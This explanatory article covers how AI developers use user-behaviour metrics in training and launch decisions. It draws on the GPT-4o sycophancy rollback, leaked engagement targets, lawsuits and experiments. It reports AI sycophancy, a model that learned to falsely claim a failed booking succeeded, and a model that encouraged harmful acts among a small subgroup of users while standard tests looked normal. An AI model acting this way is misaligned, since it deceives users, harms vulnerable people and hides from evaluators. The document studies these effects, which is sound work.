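# Disclosure rules for AI training objectives and product metrics

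## How user behaviour enters the training and release of AI models

Disclosure rules for AI training objectives and product metrics are existing or proposed requirements that developers of AI chatbots state what they train their models to achieve and which measures they use to judge the result. Some of this information concerns what users do, such as whether they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which of two answers they choose, how long they chat and whether they come back. A user-behaviour metric is any measure of what users do. An engagement metric is a user-behaviour metric that tracks how much or how often people use the product, such as the number of daily active users.

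Developers use metrics of user behaviour to train models and to choose which version to release, but they publish little about how they do so. The main worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms the users' interests. People often like agreeable answers, so a developer that trains for approval may make its model more agreeable as well as more useful.

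### Post-training

A chatbot begins as a base model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then teach it how to behave with users, in a set of stages called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with post-training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

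Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or existing models write good responses to a wide range of requests, and developers train the model to reproduce them. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into post-training, describes this step as teaching the model to imitate. Each example shows the model one good answer, but doesn't show which of two passable answers is better.

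Reinforcement learning provides that comparison. In the classic method, paid labellers read two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many such choices until it can score any answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop that follows for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, the system rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A score used this way is called a reward signal. In mathematics and programming, the signal can come from an automatic check of the answer. No such check exists for how warm a reply should be, or for whether the model should tell a user she is wrong.

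Paying labellers for their choices is expensive, while users of a deployed chatbot supply theirs for free. Lambert puts a smaller labelling contract at about $500,000. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, an account of work at Meta, that expert labellers follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgements may not match ordinary users' priorities. Developers therefore have good reasons to want user feedback in training, and a disclosure rule need not assume bad faith.

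### Several rewards in one score

Developers rarely train on a single reward. OpenAI says that in choosing signals for ChatGPT it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Developers usually combine such signals in a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ, where each r is a reward and each w is its reward weight, which sets how much it counts relative to the others. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026), which proposes an alternative, calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround for conflicting objectives.

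Which answer scores higher can depend on the weights, as in this invented example. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. A frank answer that points out the flaw scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for predicted thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for predicted thumbs-up. If w is the weight on thumbs-up and 1 − w the weight on quality, the frank answer totals 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The totals are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, or w ≈ 0.29, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above that.

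| Weight on thumbs-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.63 | Frank |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Frank |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Flattering |

A developer could truthfully write "we use thumbs-up data in training" for every row of this table. Readers therefore learn little about what behaviour the training encourages if a developer names a signal without giving its weight.

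The weight alone can also mislead, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the developer halves every thumbs-up score, so that the two answers get 0.2 and 0.45. The turning point moves to about 0.44, and at a weight of 0.4 the frank answer now gets the higher total reward, where the flattering one did before. Many training methods rescale rewards automatically. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a method that standardises each reward separately within the group of answers to one prompt before adding the rewards up. If the group contains only the two answers in the example, this method keeps the order of the scores but discards the size of the gaps, so the turning point becomes exactly 0.5.

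Liu and colleagues also found that when one objective is much easier than another, the model often pursues the easier reward whatever its weight. Their rewards were for accuracy, format and length, so the finding applies to user feedback only by analogy. They tested a remedy that adds a condition: the easier reward counts only once the harder one passes a threshold. If thumbs-up in the invented example counted only for answers with a quality score of at least 0.7, the frank answer would win at every weight, and someone who knew the weights but not the condition would predict the wrong result.

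Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that when two rewards tend to rise together, a weighted sum counts the part they share twice. Suppose standardised scores for quality and thumbs-up have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5. By their formula, the covariance of the total with the thumbs-up score is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, three times the stated weight. They add that whether this is a distortion depends on what the developer meant the weight to measure. The example is realistic, since Han and colleagues found that users' approval and labellers' ratings of helpfulness were positively correlated. Correcting for correlation can also go wrong. In a mathematics test with two almost identical rewards, Olaleye and colleagues' method for removing correlation drove the reward for answer format down from 0.67 to 0.13, even though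 they had given format a positive weight of 0.3.

Weights can still be useful to an outsider, but a list of them needs to come with the scale of each score and the rule for combining the scores, or with a test of how the model's behaviour changes when a weight changes.

### User behaviour as a reward signal

User behaviour enters a model most directly through the reward. Han and colleagues list possible sources: thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. They chose the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a model to estimate the probability that an answer would earn a heart. This model can score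 answers that no user has seen, which makes such a rare reaction usable in training.

Hearts were chosen partly because they were linked to later use. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user was still active in the second week. The reward was therefore partly a proxy for retention, which an outsider would not learn from the words "user feedback".

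Han and colleagues also found that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and what they call AI bonding, often at the end of a chat. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), a study with the online marketplace eBay, found that feedback tools across the industry are often hard to find and use unclear terms, which probably further narrows the group of users who give feedback.

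The Meta researchers published their reward weights, which were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions of the model, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts, depending on the version. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so a weight of 0.1 did not mean a tenth of every answer's score. Some methods have no reward weight to report. Direct preference optimisation, which *WildTrace* lists among the three standard techniques, uses no separate reward and trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. If users' choices supply some of those pairs, their share of the data has much the same effect as a weight, but a rule that covered only reward weights would not require developers to disclose it.

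### User behaviour in the launch decision

After training, a developer decides whether to release a candidate model to all users. This decision rests partly on A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product and compare what they do. In OpenAI's account of its process in 2025, a candidate first went through automated tests of ability, hands-on trials by staff and safety evaluations. The company then gave it to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. Favourable results from these user tests can outweigh other evidence, as they did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew within days for sycophancy.

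A/B tests shape a model's behaviour less precisely than rewards do, because they compare whole models rather than score single answers. But a developer that repeatedly keeps the version users rate highest is still selecting for whatever earns high ratings.

Developers can use predicted user behaviour in place of a live test. Han and colleagues ran ten earlier versions of their chatbot model on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted hearts and the change in actual hearts in past A/B tests. They concluded that the prediction could help decide whether to release a model, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, but warned that on its own it would mainly capture positive tone.

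Training and testing can look identical to users. When a chatbot shows two answers and asks which is better, the company may be gathering data for the next round of training or only comparing two candidate models, and Lambert notes that the use varies by application. A company that promises not to train on a metric could therefore still use it to decide which models to release.

### User behaviour as a target for product teams

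Companies also set goals for the people who build the product. These goals affect the model indirectly, by influencing which features a team proposes, which experiments it runs and which reward signals it asks for. Lambert observes that product questions quickly become post-training questions, because post-training is the fastest and cheapest stage at which to add something to a model.

Public evidence on targets comes from company statements and press reports, which often rely on unnamed insiders. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. It did not say how it weighs return visits against anything else. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised *New York Times* reporting that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures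 of success for ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that OpenAI had aimed for one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025 and fallen short.

A memo by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connects such goals to training. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The article also reports that an earlier shift towards using these signals had produced a large rise in daily active users on the company's internal dashboards.

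### What to disclose, to whom and when

Developers already publish several kinds of document that could carry this information. A model card, issued with a model, briefly describes its intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card, which developed from the model card, is a developer's longer report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the developer wants its model to behave. A transparency report, published at intervals or at a release, describes how a company has applied its policies or met its legal duties.

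A behaviour specification sets out an aim, but the rewards used in training may not serve it. A company could publish an excellent specification and still train its models for something else. Lambert says it is a major unknown how much effort developers put into making models follow these documents.

The five items to disclose are the reward signals, their weights, the metrics behind launch decisions, the targets of product teams, and the results of tests for effects such as sycophancy. A list of signals is easy for a company to provide but, as the worked example showed, does not establish the direction of training. Test results give evidence about the behaviour users encounter but do not explain its cause. Targets may be the hardest to define in a rule, since a company can pursue a goal without writing it down.

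How much detail is practical depends on the audience. RLHF Book's *Product, UX, and Model Character*, an earlier version of Lambert's chapter on model character, lists a model's designers, outside developers and the public among those a behaviour specification serves, and links the public's interest to regulatory oversight. An auditor needs a table of weights that would be of little use to a parent deciding whether a child should use a chatbot. Tiered disclosure gives the public, vetted researchers, auditors and regulators different levels of detail, as the EU's Digital Services Act already does for large online platforms.

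The timing of disclosure matters because companies change chatbots between launches. Disclosure could be required before a release, with it, at fixed intervals or after something has gone wrong. OpenAI said it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year in ChatGPT, each involving new post-training. It also said that it describes its safety testing in system cards for big new launches. A disclosure rule that applied only when a company announced a new model would not have covered any of the five updates.

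## What the records of deployed chatbots show

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a chatbot's behaviour is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users. The company published an explanation, and current and former staff later gave reporters a fuller one. There is much less evidence about other chatbots, and it comes from leaks, company announcements and lawsuits.

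### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past chats and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial individually. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a term to a weighted sum can reduce the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal measured or the weight of either signal.

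The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec discourages it, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh favourable results against a few testers' impressions, and they launched because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

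Staff watched early use for two days after the release. Late on Sunday 27 April they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation, to reduce the update's bad effects quickly. On Monday they began a full return to an earlier version, which took about a day. The system prompt may also have been part of the cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote on X that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. A disclosure rule limited to reward signals would not cover system prompts.

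OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including those involving personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that it had given too little detail in its release notes. It promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations, but not to disclose the signals used in training.

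Three months later, in the Georgetown Law brief, four former US government technologists found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and not arranged independent verification. They still wanted to know who had authorised the release, what score a model needed to pass, how the update had compared with earlier versions and how the company had informed users who received the flattering answers.

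### What staff told reporters

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) drew on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. Engineers had built many versions of the April update and kept a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests of that handful, users preferred the answers from a version staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

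OpenAI did not mention the return rate in its account of the launch. The company had listed "usage patterns" among the things it examines in A/B tests, but it explained the decision to launch only by saying that users liked the model. A reader of the post could reasonably have concluded that approval was the only user-behaviour metric in favour of HH.

The two accounts also differ on what the testers said. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify them as the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off, and the article describes HH as too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in testing could still be true if the discussion stayed outside the formal review. But the difference matters for judging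 how much the company knew when it overruled the team.

After the withdrawal, staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic, though less so. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG to preserve that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

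The interviews also show that return rates had become an important measure by April 2025. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who had judged their work by how impressive the technology was.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong defended the metric to the newspaper. She said the company builds ChatGPT to help people reach their goals and watches whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." The argument has some merit because few people keep using a tool that doesn't help them. But people who depend on a chatbot for company also return every day, and a return rate counts them the same way as people it helps. OpenAI had some evidence of this problem from its research with the Massachusetts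 Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because people who are already lonely may use a chatbot more.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees, according to four of them with access to the company's Slack. He said that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo of goals, one of which was to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Faster answers or a new feature could also raise daily use, and none of the employees' accounts establishes that OpenAI trained a model to meet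 the target.

### User signals after the rollback

A more direct link to training appeared in December. Altman sent staff a "code red" memo on Monday 1 December, and by the next day the Associated Press (2025) had relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report on it that mentioned speed, reliability and personalisation. The memo's instruction to make better use of user signals became public about a week later. Schechner and colleagues explained that these signals include one-click feedback from users, as distinct from professionals' evaluations of answers. They reported that an earlier shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and that Altman now believed the company had mitigated the worst of this.

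People involved in training also told the *Journal* about a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and engineers turned the choices into training data for GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on this data did little better on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers kept relying on the data in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. In its May post, OpenAI had listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward but mentioned side-by-side comparisons only as part of A/B testing. If the newspaper's account is right, the post left out a large source of training data drawn from users.

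Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, adds that the memo called for OpenAI to top LM Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' choices between two answers. Outsiders could see the rankings but could not have known from them that the company had made the top spot a target.

OpenAI has volunteered some facts of this kind at launch. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers a request. OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. The description gives no weights for these signals, and because the training is continuous, the router may behave differently a month after the announcement. For the later GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI said that it considered feedback from users who had preferred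 GPT-4o's warmth, as Fortune (2026) reported. This could mean anything from adding a new reward signal to having a designer read complaints.

### Other developers

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on documents and on interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of Musk's company xAI and its sister company X. Two people said that from mid-2025 Musk repeatedly championed in meetings a metric called "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to xAI's chatbot, Grok. Musk and xAI did not respond to the reporters' questions.

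The reporters also obtained source code from Grok's website with the instructions for its companion characters. One character, Ani, was instructed to be jealous and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Another was instructed to offer a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. These instructions are the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a developer set out to prolong conversations, because they are the actual text the developer wrote. They are not evidence about reward signals, because a company can pursue longer sessions through a system prompt alone and could then truthfully report that it trains on no engagement metric.

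Outsiders may not learn much from a metric's name. Around New Year 2024, Musk publicised a figure for "user seconds" on X. Fortune (2024) pointed out that no competitor used the measure and that basic facts about it were missing, such as whether it was cumulative across all users. The figure was a seven-day average taken over the holidays, when many people had more time for their phones.

Some figures on Grok became public because its owner, SpaceX, planned to list on the stock market. Drawing on disclosures tied to the listing, Pulse 2.0's *SpaceX* reports 117 million users, about 1.9 million of whom paid for the premium SuperGrok tiers. Investors use such totals to judge the size of a business, but the totals do not show whether xAI trains Grok to lengthen conversations.

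Meta's record is the most exact on training because its researchers chose to publish the paper on "Love" reactions described earlier, including the reward weights and the link to retention. Little is public about such decisions for Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one before April 2025. The test's existence doesn't show how Anthropic uses its own user-behaviour metrics.

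### What lawsuits have exposed

Lawsuits have so far revealed mostly conversations rather than internal metrics, although courts can order companies to hand over documents. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June against OpenAI and Altman, alleges that the company designed ChatGPT to keep users hooked because long conversations yield training data and paid subscriptions. It cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT said yes about ten times as often as no. It also cites a former OpenAI safety researcher's review of one user's chats, which found that the chatbot agreed with the user in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

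These figures describe the model's behaviour but cannot show whether OpenAI intended it, as Florida alleges, or produced it by mistake, as the company maintains. The Florida Attorney General makes all allegations except those about public statements "upon information and belief", and cites no internal reward weight, A/B test result or retention target. The evidence on engagement consists of press reports, academic studies and OpenAI's own posts.

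Private lawsuits tend to have the same gap, because users have their chat logs but not the company's dashboards. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case in which a woman alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her.

Kentucky's case against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, shows how redaction adds to the delay. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that the state sued on 8 January, a month after 42 attorneys general had urged more than a dozen companies to guard against sycophantic and delusional outputs. The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports that the platform has more than 20 million monthly users and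 that the state wants civil penalties and an order against what it calls dangerous technology.

The unredacted complaint became public only in October. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) reports that it contains chats from 2025 in which characters sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves. *Character.AI 再遭指控被指输出有害建议* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same Reuters report, cites a user's message to the company's help centre in March 2025, complaining that a character had told them to jump off a bridge. The message is evidence that the company received a warning, but not of how many others it received or what it trained its models to do. Character.AI has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026).

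Other proceedings against the company may never reveal more. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, settled a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. Google denies any part in developing Character.AI's products. Settlements usually end a case before trial, so less of the evidence becomes public. Several states have also investigated Character.AI, which is now bankrupt. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes their findings only as potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. The states also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on use by minors.

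A legal dispute over lost readers made some user-behaviour metrics public. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) reports on a court brief with Microsoft data showing that people clicked on links less often in Bing Chat than in ordinary search. The brief also quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that users "won't click" links. *OpenAI's Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an 'Existential Threat'* (Katz, 2026) describes internal messages, unsealed by a court in the same month, about the threat that chatbots pose to news publishers. Litigation reveals metrics relevant to the legal claim, and lawyers in such a dispute have little reason to ask about reward weights.

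### How long the facts took to come out

| Fact | When it happened | Route to the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals used to train GPT-5's router | August 2025 | Company announcement | None |
| "Code red" memo | 1 December 2025 | Leak | One day; about a week for the passage on user signals |
| Thumbs-up reward in the GPT-4o update | April 2025 | Company post after the failure | One week |
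| Goal of 5% more daily users | October 2025 | Staff accounts to reporters | Under two months |
| Daily return to HH and the overruled team | April 2025 | Staff accounts to reporters | Seven months |
| Use of side-by-side choices in training (LUPO) | By April 2025 | Staff accounts to reporters | At least seven months |
| "User active seconds" at xAI | From mid-2025 | Former staff and documents | Several months |
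| Complaint to Character.AI's help centre | March 2025 | Unredacted state lawsuit | 19 months |
| Clicks on links in Bing Chat | 2023 or later | Court brief | Up to three and a half years |

OpenAI's own statements were among the quickest to appear, but its post on GPT-4o omitted the return rate. Facts about return rates and growth goals came from employees, some of whom feared losing their jobs if named. GPT-4o's main updates in its first year came every few months, so after a seven-month delay, a company may have replaced a model before outsiders learn how the company chose it.

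### How far the cases can be generalised

These records cannot show how often developers put user metrics ahead of staff concerns. Most of the detail concerns one company, and reporters investigated HH because it had failed in public. A launch would leave no public trace if a behaviour team objected and won, or if it lost and nobody noticed the result. The records also cannot show how common harm is. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters found these cases among some 800 million weekly users, so the count is a minimum and cannot be used to calculate a rate. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this includes people whose illness had nothing to do with the chatbot.

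The cases also cannot show whether disclosure would have changed a decision. Before the launch of HH, a notice that OpenAI was adding a thumbs-up reward would probably have alarmed few outsiders, since its own engineers thought the change beneficial. The company had no sycophancy results to publish because its launch process did not test for sycophancy. A duty to run such a test, or to record why managers had overruled the behaviour team, seems more likely to have made a difference, though this is a guess about how people would act under commercial pressure. GG gives less reason to expect disclosure to help, because OpenAI kept it as the default even though Altman had said publicly that recent versions were too sycophantic. After the publicity of April 2025, OpenAI sped up its work on sycophancy tests but continued to pursue daily use and user signals.

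Even the cause of the GPT-4o failure is partly uncertain. OpenAI wrote only that each of the combined changes "may have played a part", and it has not published a comparison of the same model with and without the thumbs-up reward. To measure how user feedback affects a model, researchers need experiments that change only the feedback.

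## What experiments on training with user feedback show

Experiments indicate that a developer's choice of user-behaviour metric, and the weight given to it, can change a chatbot's behaviour enough to be worth disclosing. The evidence is strongest for ratings, because Meta ran a field test in which three versions of a model differed only in the weight given to one rating. Companies have shown that they can increase time spent and return visits, but have published little on whether users end up better off.

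### Ratings

In Meta's test, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to one of the three versions, which gave different weights to "Love" reactions, or hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
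| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model that imitates paid labellers, not from users. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. Meta could have described either version as learning from positive user reactions, but helpfulness fell four times as much in one as in the other.

The gains in hearts are small in absolute terms. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million answers from the baseline version receive about 1,000 hearts, and a million from the version with the highest weight receive about 1,280. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as an independent trial, although one person may send many. The 28% gain would probably remain statistically significant after a correction for this, but the 9.7% gain was only just significant and might not.

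The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while the length of answers hardly changed. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close the conversation. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and the model learned to produce farewells. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Training for longer sessions would have pushed the model in the opposite direction, which is a reason for disclosure rules to require the specific metric and not just whether a company "optimises for engagement".

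The reward model for hearts had other faults. It gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal, and filtering the training data barely helped. Its scores were also poor at separating true answers from false ones. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users may have no easy way to check whether a pleasing answer is a good one.

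A second Meta team had similar trouble with thumbs-up clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of the models behind the invented characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A model trained to predict these clicks therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions and rewarded flattery. The team compared this to the sycophancy seen in ChatGPT and decided not to use such predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

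They did, however, use predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation of the chat to help choose which of several chatbot answers to the same prompt went into the training data. A disclosure rule limited to rewards in reinforcement learning would not cover this use.

Both Meta teams combined user signals with other objectives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested a harsher case, with ratings as the main reward and some users who approved of harmful answers. They used language models to simulate users, who gave a thumbs up or down to answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model. The researchers then retrained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

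In one setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed. The simulated users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or committing violence, and the model learned to encourage them. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model still learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving the other 98% proper advice.

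Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad answers, so the results do not show how likely this behavior is in a commercial chatbot. They do show that standard safeguards can fail if it occurs. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data had little effect, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant then switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of their trips.

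Published test scores might not reveal the problem. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. A developer could truthfully report a reassuring average while a small group of users received dangerous advice. Williams and colleagues recommend checking the model on conversations like those in its training data, but outsiders do not have that data.

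### How agreeable answers affect users

Training for ratings matters more if the behaviour it encourages harms people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a Reddit dispute whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 participants had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

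Participants who received agreement rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than those who received criticism. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were smallest in the live chats, at about one point out of seven for being in the right and half a point for willingness to take those steps. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

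Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the agreeable answers 9% to 15% higher. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, they also trusted the agreeable model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. This is the best evidence that ratings and return visits can reward behaviour that worsens users' judgement. A developer comparing two versions on those metrics alone would probably have chosen the more sycophantic one.

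The size of the harm is less certain, because the experiments had no neutral group. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in a preprint of the same title that, in the live chats, they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

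The live chats also dealt with ambiguous disputes, in which some participants may have been in the right. The imagined disputes avoided this problem, since a crowd had already judged them, but participants had less at stake. All three experiments measured what people said they would do after a single exchange, not whether they later made up with the other person or came back to the chatbot.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases. The comparison shows that sycophancy is common, but not which part of training caused it.

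In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Participants who thought it came from an AI trusted the source less, but its agreement with them affected their judgement just as much. The researchers did not test a notice explaining that a company had trained its model for approval, which might work differently. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on notices to users alone, and the researchers recommend that regulators require tests of a model's behaviour before release.

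### Choices between answers

Reporters found that OpenAI had used people's choices between two answers to train GPT-4o. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of this kind of training by training two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the choices of a simulated audience.

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each task, 20 simulated customers, voters or readers chose between two messages, and the researchers trained the models on the one most of them preferred. In a second method, they also trained the models to predict the reasons the audience gave. The prompts told the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o then checked the messages for five kinds of misbehaviour, and human evaluators confirmed its checks were accurate.

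| Share of messages with each problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

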